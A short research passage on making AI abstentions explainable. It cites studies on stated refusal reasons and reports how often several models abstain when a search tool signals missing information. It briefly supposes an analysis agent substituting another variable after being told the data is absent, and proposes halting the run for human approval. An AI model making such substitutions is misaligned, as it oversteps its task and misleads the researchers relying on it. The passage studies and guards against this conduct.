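Two systems for answering questions require a reason for each refusal. In *PassiveQA* (2026), code selects the reason before a language model writes the reply. The reason can be that the question is too vague, that the stored information has no connection to it, or that the required variables are absent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on examples in which it declines and then asks a clarifying question or names the missing information. A stated reason makes a refusal easy to check. For example, a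 researcher who reads "this cohort has no diet variable" can look for one in the list of columns.

Telling a model that the information is missing may not be enough to make it abstain. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents search questions that the available documents could not answer. With an ordinary search tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24.4% of them. When the tool instead returned an explicit refusal, they abstained on 83.7%. The same change raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%.

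Searching documents differs from analysing a dataset, and newer models may rely more on what they learned in training. But software that checks an analysis agent's plan against the dataset's columns could send the agent a similar message. If the agent can still substitute another variable after receiving the message, the software should stop the run until a person approves the change.
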